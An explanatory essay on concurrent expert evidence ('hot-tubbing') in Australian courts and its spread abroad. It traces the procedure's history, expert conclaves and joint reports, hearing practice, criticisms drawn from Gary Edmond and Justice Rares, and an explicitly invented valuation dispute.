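# Concurrent expert evidence ("hot-tubbing") and how well it exposes flaws in complex testimony

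## Why courts began to question opposing experts together

Concurrent expert evidence is a court procedure in which experts on opposite sides of a dispute testify together, issue by issue. Australian judges developed it, and it is informally called the "hot tub" or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually confer before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they take the oath together, sit side by side, and work through the disputed issues with the judge, the lawyers and each other. An expert may make an extended statement, comment on a rival's opinion and question the rival directly. The legal scholar Gary Edmond reports in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that a session usually involves two to four experts, though some are considerably larger. The Federal Court judge Rares recalls in *Using the "Hot Tub"* (2017) watching experts in such sessions debate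 pharmaceutical patents, metallurgy, the navigation of container ships in a gale and the right flooring for elephant enclosures.

### How an adversarial trial hears experts

Concurrent evidence developed as a departure from the adversarial trial, which Australia inherited from England and shares with the United States. In an adversarial trial, the parties choose and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides between them. Most witnesses may describe only what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, because the judge or jury would otherwise have to draw conclusions in a field they do not know.

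Each side finds and pays its own expert, and the parties exchange the experts' written reports before the trial. When the plaintiff presents its case, its lawyer questions its expert about their opinion, a stage called examination-in-chief (in many courts the written report now replaces most of this questioning). The defendant's lawyer then cross-examines the expert to test the evidence. The plaintiff's remaining witnesses follow. The defendant's expert goes through the same stages only when the defendant's case opens, which may be days or weeks later.

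Complaints about this arrangement are old. The most persistent is about adversarial bias, an expert's tendency, deliberate or not, to favour the party that called them. Some of this bias comes from money and loyalty, and some from selection. In the 1870s the English judge Sir George Jessel described how a party would consult half a dozen experts, call the three who agreed with its case, and pay off the others. He knew of a case in which one side went through 68 people before it found one who would support it. Even if all 68 were honest, the court would still have heard a very unrepresentative opinion.

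A second group of complaints concerns cross-examination. It is supposed to correct for a partial or careless expert, but it depends on a lawyer who may not understand the subject, and the witness may answer only what the lawyer asks. Peter McClellan, a New South Wales judge whose speeches Edmond collects, said that many well-qualified people refused to testify because they saw the process as a game of half-truths in which they could not tell the court what it needed to know. Skilled questioning can also discredit a witness without testing the analysis. Rares retells the story of the English barrister Norman Birkett, who opened his cross-examination of an engineer about a car fire by asking for the coefficient of expansion of brass. The engineer could not even follow the question and lost his credibility as a witness, although the exchange had shown the court more about his composure than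 about the fire. Critics later pointed out that the answer depends on the proportions of copper and zinc in the brass, so a better expert might have turned the question back on Birkett.

Judges also had to rely on memory to compare experts who testified separately. Peter Heerey, another Federal Court judge, complained of having to compare a witness in the box with the "half-remembered evidence of another expert" from weeks before. By then, the facts that the earlier expert had assumed might no longer hold. Those assumptions mattered because, as Rares found as a barrister, they were often the real source of the dispute. Each expert had started from the facts that the client's lawyers supplied, and nobody had asked either of them what would follow from the other side's facts. Two experts who would have agreed, given the same assumptions, could therefore spend days in the witness box appearing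 to disagree.

### What Australian judges said in 1997

Until the late 1990s, these were the complaints of individual judges. In mid-1997 the Australian Institute of Judicial Administration sent a questionnaire to all 478 judges in the country, and 244 of them (51%) replied. Freckelton, Reddy and Selby published the results in *Australian Judicial Perspectives on Expert Evidence* (1999). Of the judges who answered the question on expert bias, 27.6% had encountered it "often" and 68.1% "occasionally". 35.4% often saw cross-examiners fail to hold an expert to account. About a fifth often had difficulty weighing one expert's opinion against another's, and 47% had at least occasionally encountered evidence too complex for them to evaluate adequately.

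The questionnaire also asked each judge to name the single most serious problem with expert evidence. The replies divided as follows.

| Most serious problem | Share of 244 judges |
|---|---|
| Bias of the expert | 34.8% |
| Failure to prove the basis of the opinion | 13.9% |
| Poor examination-in-chief | 13.9% |
| Poor cross-examination | 10.7% |
| Difficult language | 9.8% |
| Other | 6.1% |
| Expert strays outside the field of expertise | 5.7% |
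| Expert does not answer the question | 4.9% |

For years afterwards, reformers quoted the finding that bias ranked first. *Judging Surveys* (Edmond, 2005) argued that the finding could not support the reliance they placed on it. Bias ranked first partly because it was a single answer, while the failings of lawyers were spread over several. If failure to prove the basis of an opinion, poor examination-in-chief and poor cross-examination are combined as "failure of advocacy", that category ranks first with 38.5%. If bias is split into deliberate and unwitting, each has a smaller share. Answers to another question also cast doubt on the importance of bias. Some 88% of those who answered had encountered partisan experts, but when asked whether this was a significant problem for fact-finding in their own court, 46.7% said yes and 52.4% said no.

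Edmond also argued that if judges can recognise bias, they can discount it, so it is hardly a serious problem, and if they cannot, their answers about how often they meet it are worth little. Both points reflected a broader objection that the survey treated one profession's opinions as a description of what happens in court. Judges had every reason to blame experts, and the study's main proposals required nothing of judges.

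The dilemma seems too neat to me, since a judge may spot the crude cases and miss the subtle ones. Regrouping the answers is also a choice, no more natural than the original list. But the broader objection holds. The survey is good evidence that Australian judges widely believed experts were partisan, but it does not measure how partisan the experts were. It is also old, and the psychologist Martire (2016), in *Judicial attitudes towards expert evidence*, considers its findings no longer current.

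The ranking of judges' concerns matters less to the case for concurrent evidence than the dispute over it suggests. Rares reads the same table as a tie, with 35% of judges most worried about bias and another 35% about how experts present their evidence and lawyers test it. Judges in either group had a reason to let a rival expert take over some of the questioning. There is a hint of this in the survey, where 84% of those who answered the question said it helped to have experts in court while other experts testified. A few respondents went further and recommended the hot tub by name.

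### Other remedies

One response was to tell experts whom they served. English judges had already done so, notably in a 1993 shipping case, the *Ikarian Reefer*, which held that an expert should give the court independent and unbiased assistance and never act as an advocate. In 1998 the Federal Court of Australia issued similar guidelines, stating that an expert's paramount duty is to the court and not to the person who retains the expert. Freckelton and colleagues wanted every expert to sign a declaration along these lines. They conceded that such declarations do very little to make an expert accountable in the courtroom, and an expert with an unconscious bias can sign one in good faith.

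Courts could also appoint their own expert. In the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *A Brief History of Concurrent Evidence* (2004), Justice Garry Downes, who headed the tribunal, explained his doubts about this approach. Experts may disagree because a question divides their discipline, not just because they are partisan, and whoever picks the court's expert may then unknowingly pick the answer. In important cases, he added, the parties will bring their own experts anyway, so that "two experts are replaced by three". Concurrent evidence changed how the court heard experts but still let the parties choose them, so it did not address the sort of selection that Jessel had described.

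### From experiment to rule

Edmond traces the basic technique to experiments in the 1970s, after which tribunals used it from time to time and the Federal Court very occasionally. Tribunals were a natural place to start because they sit outside the ordinary courts, often to review government decisions, and some need not follow the rules of evidence. In a 1980 case about the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, Australia's highest court, the High Court, criticised what it called a "panel system of cross-examination".

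One of the first uses of concurrent evidence in court was in 1985, in *Spika Trading v Royal Insurance*, an insurance dispute over flood damage in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. The parties called five hydrologists. According to the barrister Ian Freckelton, in *Concurrent Evidence in Perspective*, Justice Rogers seated them in the body of the court and let them comment on and disagree with each other's evidence. Rogers thought the technical problems had been successfully explained, and counsel agreed that the method had shortened the hearing. By 1992 Sir Laurence Street was using the technique in arbitrations and had published standard directions for it.

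The hearing later writers quote most is *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers*, which Justice Lockhart decided in 1995 as president of the Trade Practices Tribunal. The competition regulator had authorised one grocery wholesaler, Davids, to take over another, Composite Buyers, and a third wholesaler asked the tribunal to review the decision. The tribunal heard from four economists on whether the merger would harm competition. In a passage Edmond quotes, Lockhart described his approach as getting the most from the experts while "removing them from the adversary process as far as possible".

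Lockhart waited until all the other evidence was in, so that the four economists were addressing the same facts. They took the oath one after another, and each gave an oral opinion on the issues the evidence had raised. Each then gave an opinion of the others' opinions. When the lawyers cross-examined, they could finish with one economist before turning to the next, or take one subject at a time and question any or all of the four about it. The whole process took three and a half hours. According to Australian Competition Law's case summary, *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers Limited*, the tribunal found that the merger would not be anti-competitive and allowed it.

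Lockhart wrote that the tribunal "gained assistance" from the economists. He did not say which arguments had failed under a rival's comment, or how long four economists would have taken to testify separately, so the case is better evidence that the method was feasible than that it worked. It did establish a pattern in which experts first criticised each other in their own words and then faced full cross-examination.

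The Federal Court amended its rules in 1998 to make such sessions easier to hold. Two years later the Australian Law Reform Commission, a federal advisory body, recommended that courts encourage experts to testify in panels "wherever appropriate", and urged the Family Court and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to write rules on the Federal Court's model. In support, the commission quoted the Federal Court's account that its judges found it fairer to compare opinions they had heard together, that experts approved, and that there was "symbolic and practical importance" in taking experts out of the camp of the party that had called them. These reports all came from people who had chosen the procedure. In 2004 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal still knew of no empirical study of whether concurrent evidence was effective, and was carrying out its own.

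That tribunal, which reviews federal government decisions, had begun using concurrent evidence in about 2000. Its leading example was a dispute over the boundary of the Coonawarra wine region, with panels of viticulturists, soil scientists, geographers and historians. The parties had expected six months of hearings, and the case took five weeks. The six months was only a forecast, so the comparison does not reliably show how much time the method saved. Downes was more interested in whether the method would suit the tribunal's daily work. As he saw it, the Federal Court had designed it for big cases in which leading experts argued over questions at the frontier of their field, while his tribunal was trying it on back injuries and psychiatric claims.

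The change went furthest in New South Wales. The state's Supreme Court introduced joint conferences of experts for professional negligence cases in 1999 and added them to its general rules in 2000. McClellan made joint testimony a regular practice as chief judge of the Land and Environment Court, and continued it when he became a chief judge of the Supreme Court. Rares, then a barrister, first encountered it in a 2004 case before McClellan about the value of an easement, a right over someone else's land. Two valuers put it at between $20 million and $30 million, and two at about $1 million. The Land and Environment Court appointed 171 experts of its own in the year to April 2005, but by 2010 it appointed none.

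### A judge without a jury

Australian judges could make these changes largely by themselves because they seldom had a civil jury to consider. Edmond notes that by the late 1980s most Australian jurisdictions had followed England and effectively abolished civil juries, which had no constitutional protection. A single judge now hears the evidence, decides the facts and writes the reasons. The judge can read the reports beforehand, interrupt an expert who becomes unclear, and ask the opposing expert seated alongside whether the answer was right. The judge can also give doubtful opinions little weight in the judgment, rather than having to keep them out of the courtroom to protect a jury, as American judges do.

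Most of this becomes awkward with a jury. Rares points out that in a criminal trial a juror's question must normally go first to the judge, who hears the lawyers on it before anyone puts it to a witness, and a discussion among experts could not continue through many such pauses. A judge who leads the questioning also takes on some of the lawyers' role, which American commentators find more troubling when a jury decides the facts.

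Several judges in the 1997 survey remarked that partisan experts did less harm in their own courts than they would before a jury, because a judge soon gets to know the regular witnesses and which side they favour. If they were right, it is odd that concurrent evidence took hold in the courts where adversarial bias was already easiest to detect. The other complaints, about questions that miss the point and testimony that the judge has half forgotten, apply just as much to a judge sitting alone, and they may explain the procedure's appeal to judges better than bias does.

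## The experts' private meeting and joint report

Much of the work of concurrent evidence happens before the hearing, without the judge. After the parties exchange their experts' reports, the opposing experts hold a joint conference, or conclave, usually without lawyers. They then write a joint report, which must give reasons for each remaining disagreement. Its list of disputes can become the agenda for the hearing.

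In federal cases the main guidance is the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), which has a code of conduct for experts and guidelines on concurrent evidence attached. New South Wales courts follow the state's Uniform Civil Procedure Rules, whose provisions on joint conferences date from the Uniform Rules Committee's *Uniform Civil Procedure Rules (Amendment No 12) 2006*. Both are still in use. The index of the Federal Court's *Practice Notes* still lists the October 2016 version, and the court's *Recent changes to Federal Court Rules and Practice Notes* (2026) mentions no change to expert evidence. New rules on generative AI affect what an expert has to disclose.

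### What each expert must disclose

The code of conduct is the same in both systems. Australia's chief justices approved a harmonised version, and New South Wales adopted it in December 2016 through the Uniform Rules Committee's *Uniform Civil Procedure (Amendment No 82) Rule 2016*. Under the code, experts must state the assumptions and facts behind each opinion, the reasons for it, and any literature supporting it. Their reports must also name anyone else who ran a test or supplied an opinion they rely on. Experts must identify questions outside their field and opinions that are provisional because the data or research is insufficient. They also declare that they have made all the inquiries they think desirable and have withheld nothing significant from the court.

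These requirements matter for the joint conference because an expert can check a rival's conclusion only by seeing how the rival reached it. New South Wales also requires an expert whose fee depends on the outcome, or who has agreed to wait for payment, to disclose the arrangement in the report.

Experts who change their minds on a material point must promptly give a supplementary report to the party that engaged them. In New South Wales, that party then cannot use the new report or any earlier report it affects unless it has served all of them on the other side. This prevents a party from relying on an opinion while hiding that its own expert has abandoned it.

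The rules on AI took effect in New South Wales on 3 February 2025, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Amendment to the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules* (2025). An expert there needs the court's permission to generate any of a report's content with AI, and without permission must state that AI generated none of it. If the court gives permission, the expert must identify the generated passages, name the program and version, and normally attach the prompts, according to the Personal Injury Commission's *Resolution #4 of 2025*. The Federal Court of Australia requires disclosure instead of permission. Under its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), experts must disclose any use of AI to summarise or analyse the information behind an opinion, and any other use that might reasonably affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court uses it.

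### The joint conference

A court can order the experts to confer before or after they write their reports. The Federal Court also allows experts to confer during mediation, and the results may stay confidential while the mediation lasts. If the experts meet before reaching final opinions, the court may have the parties exchange draft reports first. The New South Wales Land and Environment Court's *Annual Review 2005* suggested that many cases might benefit if experts conferred before preparing their statements of evidence. An expert who has not yet signed a report has less of a position to defend, but after an early meeting the court may never learn what each expert would have concluded alone.

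Lawyers do not attend a Federal Court conference unless the court orders otherwise. The experts meet alone, or with a facilitator if the court appoints one. The facilitator may be a registrar (a court official) or another suitable person. In New South Wales, the judge decides whether lawyers may attend. They usually stay out, according to ExpertsDirect's *Guide to Concurrent Evidence in New South Wales* (2026), though they may give basic help such as identifying documents. The state's District Court is less formal. The Law Society of NSW (2018) advised that the parties and their experts could decide for themselves how to narrow the issues, and could ask the court to order a formal conclave if they wanted one.

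The lawyers help to choose the questions. In personal injury cases in the New South Wales Supreme Court, the parties have 14 days after all the reports are in to agree on the issues for the experts, and must go back to the court if they fail. McClellan explains in *Concurrent evidence*, a chapter in the handbook for the state's judges, that each issue should help to resolve a controversy in the case and, if possible, allow a brief answer. The Federal Court wants the list in "non-tendentious language". It also expects the experts to read each other's reports and think about where they differ before they meet.

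At the conference, the experts must try to agree or, failing that, work out why they disagree. The code requires them to exercise independent judgment and forbids them to act on "any instruction or request to withhold or avoid agreement". The Federal Court of Australia also forbids lawyers to encourage an expert to disagree or otherwise try to influence the outcome. The experts need not agree, and the Federal Court notes that there is nothing inherently wrong with their reaching different conclusions. In New South Wales, an expert who is unsure how to proceed can write to the court for directions, with copies to the other experts and the parties.

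Under the New South Wales rules, nobody may refer in court to what the experts said in their conference unless the parties agree. An expert can therefore tentatively concede a point without having the concession quoted at trial.

### The joint report as evidence and agenda

The joint report goes to the court. In New South Wales, a party can put it in evidence to prove what the experts agreed. A party needs the court's permission to call any other expert on the issues the report covers. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Joint Conferences of Expert Witnesses* (2005) lists "binding experts to their position on issues" among the purposes of a joint conference. If an expert later departs from an agreement recorded in the joint report, a lawyer may use the report in cross-examination.

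At a Federal Court hearing, the judge may take the experts through the joint report issue by issue, although lawyers can also cross-examine on matters it omits. Edmond writes that in practice only the areas of disagreement ordinarily remain at issue at trial. This saves a great deal of work if the experts have sorted the issues well, but if they have agreed on something false, the judge may never hear anyone question it.

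### How the meeting can narrow a dispute

Two experts may reach opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions, used different data, answered different questions or reasoned differently from the same material. Their separate reports may not show which. In a conference, each can ask what the other would conclude from the same assumptions and data. If they would agree, their dispute is about the facts, and the judge can settle it from other evidence. If they would still disagree, they differ in their methods or professional judgment, and the hearing can concentrate on that.

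A New South Wales court can force this comparison by ordering the experts to base their joint report on specified facts or assumptions. The judge need not know whether the assumptions are true, because the experts can answer conditionally. The judge then applies their answer after hearing the eyewitnesses.

Rares gives several examples of conferences that worked. In *Australasian Performing Right Association v Monster Communications*, the experts agreed on everything once each accepted the other's assumptions, which left only questions of fact. In a shipping case, *Strong Wise v Esso*, he ordered joint reports from master mariners, naval architects and three kinds of engineer. They usually accepted a rival's opinion readily if they could take its assumptions as given. Joint reports can also show that a factual dispute does not affect any expert's opinion, so the lawyers need not spend time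 questioning ordinary witnesses about it.

His most detailed example is the 2004 dispute over the value of an easement, in which the experts' reports made a stack more than a metre high. Apart from the four valuers, most of the experts agreed on every point in their joint reports, and the few remaining disputes came down to one, two or three small points of principle. One valuer also changed his evidence because experts in another field had agreed at their conference on a point that corrected one of his assumptions and altered the cost of developing the land. Rares advocates the procedure and chose his own cases, so the examples show how a conference can narrow a dispute but are weak evidence of how often it does.

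Experts may also be answering different questions without realising it. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)*, one issue was whether a financial adviser had properly assessed its clients' risk of losing their homes. Professor Valentine had considered the risk to all of a client's assets together, including the home. Mr McMaster had asked how likely the investments were to fail so badly that the client would have to sell the home, so he had to leave the home out of the portfolio. Once they recognised the difference, they generally agreed on the analysis.

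Rares cites *Cassimatis* in support of joint conferences, but in the trial judge's account the misunderstanding came to light while the experts were testifying together. The case therefore supports joint hearings, and it shows that reports can reach the courtroom with such a confusion unresolved. Mondaq's *Expert conclaves avoiding collisions of ships in the night* warns that even after a joint process, experts may still be addressing different questions on different assumptions. It describes some courts as more willing to help set the questions and assumptions. A conference probably depends heavily on that preparation, since two experts given different questions can discuss their answers at length without discovering the difference.

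The clearest case of complete agreement is *Gangemi and Shire of Augusta-Margaret River*, a planning dispute that a Western Australian tribunal heard in 2005. According to the tribunal's account, which Edmond quotes, it asked two experts during the hearing to confer about land capability (what the land was fit for) and identify where they agreed and differed. They then gave evidence together, and by the end they had agreed on every issue of land capability and jointly drawn a plan of the productive agricultural land within the lot. The tribunal thought this far more effective than cross-examining each of them at length on their reports, and gave much of the credit to the lawyers, who had been extremely cooperative.

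These experts conferred in the middle of the hearing, so *Gangemi* is not a pure example of a pre-trial meeting. The subject may also have made agreement easier. Edmond points out that planning disputes leave room for creativity and compromise, but that a compromise suitable for land use may be quite wrong in a negligence case or between forensic scientists. Two planners can reasonably settle on a building of intermediate height, but there may be no sensible midpoint between two doctors who disagree about whether an omitted test caused a brain injury.

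### What a joint report can hide

Whoever writes the joint report has an advantage. One expert told Edmond of volunteering to write it at every conference and being astonished that the others agreed, "because you take control of the whole process". The drafter chooses how to word an issue, which reasons to put first and how much space to give a rival's objection. The others can ask for changes, but they are then editing someone else's account, and another expert described the exchange of edits as endless. A tired or less experienced expert may well sign wording that conceals a disagreement.

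Experts may disagree about what happened at their joint conference. In *Synergy Environmental Planning v Cessnock City Council (No 2)*, a 2005 decision of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, they could not agree on a true record of their conferences. They also remained far apart on the technical matters, which the court had to decide itself. That failure was at least visible to the court, but an expert who signs the report and later remembers the discussion differently is in a harder position, because the rule that keeps the conference private also excludes the best evidence of what the experts meant.

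Edmond worries most that experts will agree too easily. He imagines three neurosurgeons meeting without the lawyers or the judge present. By agreeing, they could dispose of the case and avoid cross-examination while still collecting substantial fees. They may also share an interest in limiting their profession's liability. Once they have agreed, a party will find it hard to explore how they did so or to reopen the "facts" they settled.

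Edmond bases this argument on the experts' incentives and gives no example of such a bargain, though one would be hard to find because the conference is private. Experts trained in the same methods can also share a mistaken assumption and agree on it in good faith. Cross-examination might not have exposed the mistake either, but their agreement removes the occasion to try.

The code also gives weak protection against false disagreement. It forbids experts to withhold agreement at a lawyer's request, but a judge faced with two deadlocked experts has no easy way to tell stubbornness from an honest difference of opinion. Edmond doubts that judges have the technical knowledge to make the distinction. He also notes that the reforms provide little guidance on how to prove a breach or what the penalty would be.

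### Keeping the lawyers out

The Federal Court of Australia excludes lawyers so that the experts can have a comprehensive discussion of their field. A lawyer in the room could remind an expert how much a concession would damage the client's case, or turn a technical conversation into a negotiation. Even a silent lawyer might make it harder for an expert to admit a mistake in front of the people paying the bill. Courts and experts favour joint conferences, but the parties' lawyers are "more equivocal", as Ross, a partner in a Sydney law office, writes in *Joint conferences of experts a blessing or a curse*.

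Their unease is understandable. Kerin Benson Lawyers describe a 2015 building case, *Owners Strata Plan 72381 v Meriton*, in which the two sides' experts had given vastly different estimates for repairing the defects, then agreed in their joint report. The firm uses the case to illustrate what happens when "your expert's evidence changes dramatically". In New South Wales, the client cannot easily recover from such a change, because it needs permission to call another expert on the same issue.

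Edmond predicts that lawyers who lose control of the conference will try to regain it by choosing experts who are unlikely to make damaging concessions, or to be manoeuvred into them by a rival, and who know how to protect a case while remaining credible to the judge. These are likely to be seasoned professional witnesses, the people reformers complained about. If he is right, excluding lawyers from the meeting results in experts who are less willing to change their positions.

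Some professional advice is consistent with this. ExpertsDirect, a firm that supplies experts to lawyers, warns that an expert can lose a case from the beginning by making an "undesired concession" in the conclave. It recommends thorough preparation because a well-informed expert will be less likely to change their mind there. The firm has an interest in selling carefully chosen and prepared experts, and it also tells experts in the same guide to remember their duty to the court. Preparing an expert is also different from choosing a stubborn one, and an expert who knows the material may have good reasons not to give way. The guide shows that lawyers have the incentive Edmond describes, but not that they now choose different experts because of it.

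Geoffrey Davies, a former appeal judge in Queensland, similarly predicted that lawyers would audition experts for concurrent evidence and suggest beforehand how best to answer questions. Rares replied that Jessel had complained of auditions more than a century earlier, and that a lawyer can coach an expert just as easily for a traditional trial. In his experience, experts take the code seriously and value their reputations. He added that joint reports often show that one party's case will succeed or fail on a critical point, which he took as proof that experts retain their independence.

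This is a good answer to the claim that experts merely follow their clients. If lawyers could reliably find experts who never conceded, joint reports would rarely defeat a client's case. It is less effective against Edmond's other objection, because experts who are independent of their clients may still defer to each other or share a mistake. Rares also relies on what he has seen as a judge and barrister, and does not count how often such agreements occur.

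A neutral facilitator can deal with some of these problems without bringing the parties' lawyers back. In some Federal Court cases, particularly over native title (Indigenous people's traditional rights to land), a registrar drafts all or part of the report and asks the experts to confirm that it accurately reflects their opinions. This takes the drafting away from the most assertive expert and might have prevented the dispute over the record in *Synergy*. However, a registrar is unlikely to notice a technical mistake that all the experts share, and an outside facilitator adds to the cost of the meeting. Justice Garling of the New South Wales Supreme Court conceded in a 2015 judgment that conclaves are not easy to organise, "nor are they always cheap", though he considers them essential and their benefits usually significant.

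## The joint hearing, step by step

Once the experts have delivered their joint report, the judge decides whether they will testify together on the remaining disputes. In the Federal Court of Australia, the parties' lawyers first confer about the agenda, the order and manner of questioning, and whether to cross-examine during or after the joint session. The judge considers their views but makes the decision, and may order a joint session without notice. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which has replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, normally decides at least a week before the hearing. Its practice direction on expert evidence, in force since March 2026, favours joint sessions when the experts will address the same issues, come from similar disciplines or have comparable expertise. The tribunal also considers whether every party has a lawyer, presumably because a party without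 one would have to question a whole panel of experts.

Edmond, who spent months observing New South Wales courts in 2007 and 2008, found that most joint sessions had two distinct parts. First, the experts explained their positions and commented on each other's in an open discussion, usually with the judge presiding. The lawyers then took back control and cross-examined them. The Administrative Review Tribunal's standard procedure has the same two stages.

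### Timing, seating and the oath

The session often takes place after both sides' ordinary witnesses have finished, so that the experts can address what those witnesses said. At the Administrative Review Tribunal, the member hearing the case begins by identifying any significant facts that have emerged, and the lawyers can add to the list or dispute it. The member may then adjourn briefly so that the experts can confer again. This allows an expert whose report assumed something that a witness has since contradicted to revise the opinion before defending it. Lawyers do not always welcome this timing because, as Edmond points out, a joint session interrupts the case each side is trying to build.

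Judges usually group the experts by field. In the *Strong Wise* shipping case, Rares heard each discipline separately, so naval architects responded to other naval architects. Experts from different fields may sit together if they are needed for the same issue.

Most Australian courtrooms have a witness box built for one person, which is too small for several experts and their files, so the experts may sit in an empty jury box or at the lawyers' table. Rares gives them a single microphone, and his only rule is that whoever holds it has the floor. This keeps them from talking over each other and helps the transcriber tell the speakers apart. The Administrative Review Tribunal asks everyone to address the experts by name for the same reason.

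The experts take the oath together or one immediately after another. In New South Wales, the rules allow the judge to order successive oaths so that all the experts can make statements and answer questions in the same session. The judge may also direct each expert to explain an opinion orally, without waiting for a lawyer's questions. The *Federal Court Amendment Rules 1998 (No. 3)* gave judges of the Federal Court of Australia similar powers, including the power to have one expert give an opinion about another's. Before the discussion starts, the judge explains the procedure and warns the experts that it may differ from what they are used to.

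### The open discussion

Each expert may begin by briefly summarizing their current opinion and what they see as the main disagreements. In *Strong Wise*, one expert usually did this, and the other either accepted the summary as fair or added a few remarks. The experts then go through the joint report or another list of issues, one issue at a time.

The experts can comment on and question each other's opinions, and add to each other's answers. The Administrative Review Tribunal requires them to take part in good faith and to be willing to comment on "alternative factual premises and opinions". An expert should not refuse to say what would follow from the other side's facts. The duty to the court still applies, so an expert may defend an opinion but may not argue the client's case.

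The judge can suggest topics, ask for an explanation, or invite one expert to respond to another. Edmond found that judges commonly asked questions, sometimes a great many. Lawyers generally stay silent at this stage in the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the Federal Court's guidelines allow both judge and lawyers to question the experts as each issue comes up.

It is unclear how often experts question each other. Rares describes them exchanging views freely and often reaching a consensus as they talk. A barrister told Edmond that the ideal discussion "never happens", and that experts in the witness box were more likely to ask each other for a pencil than to point out a mistake. One expert reported very rarely volunteering information, and another thought it inappropriate to challenge a colleague's beliefs. Edmond chose these remarks from more than fifty interviews because they complicated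 the judges' favourable accounts, so they do not show how common such reticence is. But where experts are reticent, comparing their evidence depends on the judge or a lawyer asking one what was wrong with the other's answer.

### The lawyers' questions

Before cross-examining, the lawyers tell the judge which topics they want to cover. They can put the same question to every expert, or question one and then ask the others to comment. A lawyer who gets an unhelpful or baffling answer from the opposing expert can immediately ask the client's own expert whether it was right.

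The list of issues does not limit cross-examination. In the Federal Court, a judge may let a lawyer question one expert alone in the traditional way, and then ask the others about the answers. Rares says a lawyer can still attack an expert's credibility effectively. However, a lawyer cannot assume there will be a second opportunity, because the court expects to deal with questions in the joint session as far as practicable. If an issue concerns only one expert, the lawyer should tell the judge in advance, so that the judge can decide whether to deal with it separately.

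These limits have not always been clear to participants. Edmond found that some barristers were unsure whether they could cross-examine vigorously in a session meant to be less adversarial, and some experts did not know how strictly they still had to keep to the question. Another barrister told him they would cross-examine even if the judge thought it undesirable, because a party was still entitled to test the evidence.

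### The final summaries and the judge's discretion

At the end, each expert may summarise their views, which is particularly useful if an opinion has changed. Rares also uses this stage to let experts explain any point they think cross-examination distorted. He accepts that the explanation may be self-serving, so he lets the lawyers question the expert about it.

A judge could go further by summarising each dispute and asking the experts to correct the summary. Neither the Federal Court's guidelines nor the Administrative Review Tribunal's practice direction includes this step, although a judge who can ask questions throughout could take it at any point. The experts' own summaries don't fully replace it, because the experts may still not learn what the judge understood until they read the judgment.

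The judge also decides how to group the experts, how long to let them talk, when to bring in the lawyers and how many questions to ask. McClellan described the result as "a discussion chaired by the judge". The Federal Court requires the judge to keep the session fair and efficient, and to prevent one expert from overwhelming another. It does not prescribe how to handle every difficulty Edmond raises, such as an expert who makes long speeches, or a wealthy party that calls several experts against an opponent who can afford only one.

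Lawyers told Edmond they disliked how much the procedure varied from judge to judge. Rares concedes that it can vary between cases before the same judge, and even between topics in one session. He answers that cross-examination varies too, and that different disputes need different treatment. This is reasonable, but it means two hearings described as concurrent evidence may have little in common. One may be mostly a conversation between experts, while the other is mostly cross-examination with several witnesses present.

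### An invented valuation dispute

The following case is invented. Two valuers disagree about the price that an office building would have fetched on a particular date. Both divide the net rent for a year by a capitalisation rate, which is the annual return that a buyer would expect on the purchase price:

value = annual rent ÷ capitalisation rate

Expert A capitalises rent of 600,000 at 6% and arrives at 10.0 million. Expert B capitalises rent of 540,000 at 9% and arrives at 6.0 million. Their valuations differ by 4.0 million, and the experts disagree about both the rent and the capitalisation rate.

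Suppose the agenda puts rent first. The judge asks each valuer how they reached their figure. Their answers show that they agree on what the tenants pay when the building is full, but A assumed it would stay full, while B deducted 10% for periods when some floors would be empty. The building's records, now in evidence, show that about 5% of the space has been empty in a typical year. Both valuers accept a 5% deduction, which gives rent of 570,000.

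| Annual rent | Value at A's rate of 6% | Value at B's rate of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (A's original figure) | 10.0 million | 6.67 million |
| 570,000 (agreed figure) | 9.5 million | 6.33 million |
| 540,000 (B's original figure) | 9.0 million | 6.0 million |

The agreement lowers A's valuation to 9.5 million and raises B's to 6.33 million. The remaining gap of 3.17 million comes entirely from the capitalisation rate. The agreed figure of 570,000 is exactly halfway between the valuers' original figures, so the judge should still check that they had a reason for choosing it. In this case, the building's records provide one.

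The judge can now move from the rent to the rates. A took 6% from sales of buildings let to government departments on long leases. A would have to say whether any of those buildings resembled this one, where the main tenant's lease has two years to run, and what rate would suit it if that tenant left. B took 9% from sales of older buildings with short leases, and would have to say whether this building was as risky as those.

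A could also ask B whether the 9% included something for the risk of empty floors. If so, B would have counted the same risk twice, once by reducing the rent and again by raising the rate. B might concede that one percentage point was for that risk. At 8%, B's valuation would be about 7.13 million, and the gap would shrink to about 2.38 million. Part of the remaining gap might depend on whether the main tenant was likely to leave, and other witnesses could help the judge decide that.

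Now suppose the valuers testify two weeks apart. The lawyer cross-examining A focuses on A's assumption that the building will always be full. A accepts a 5% deduction, the valuation falls by half a million, and the lawyer moves on. When B testifies, the opposing lawyer gets the corresponding concession, and B's valuation rises by a third of a million. Each lawyer can tell the judge that the other side's valuer had to revise their figure under questioning. When asked about the capitalisation rate, each valuer truthfully answers that comparable sales support it, but nobody asks either of them about the sales the other had relied on.

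After this, the judge could easily believe that the main dispute was about rent, because the lawyers spent most of their time on it. The lawyers might also disagree about how much the rent mattered, because the original difference in rent is worth 1.0 million at A's rate but only 0.67 million at B's, and both calculations are correct. A judge who took the midpoint of the two revised valuations would arrive at about 7.92 million, which implies a rate of 7.2% that neither valuer had defended.

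A well-prepared lawyer could avoid this in a traditional trial by asking both valuers to use the same rent and then comparing their rates. A good joint report would already contain the arithmetic. But real valuations have many more inputs than this example. In the 2004 easement case, *Ironhill v Transgrid*, Rares expected that a traditional trial would have involved long attacks on the choice of comparable properties and on assumptions about how the land could be developed. Instead, the four valuers testified together and finished in a day and a quarter.

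### Streetmap v Google

In *Streetmap v Google*, tried in London in November 2015, the judge himself led the joint questioning of two economists. Roth (2016), in *Streetmap.EU Limited v Google Inc*, believed this was the first use of a hot tub in a British competition case. He found that it considerably shortened the economic evidence but required a lot of preparation. It also required a transcript, because he could not take proper notes while asking the questions. According to Brooks, in *New technology and competition law*, an article published by the firm that represented Google, the lawyers had only a short time to ask their own questions.

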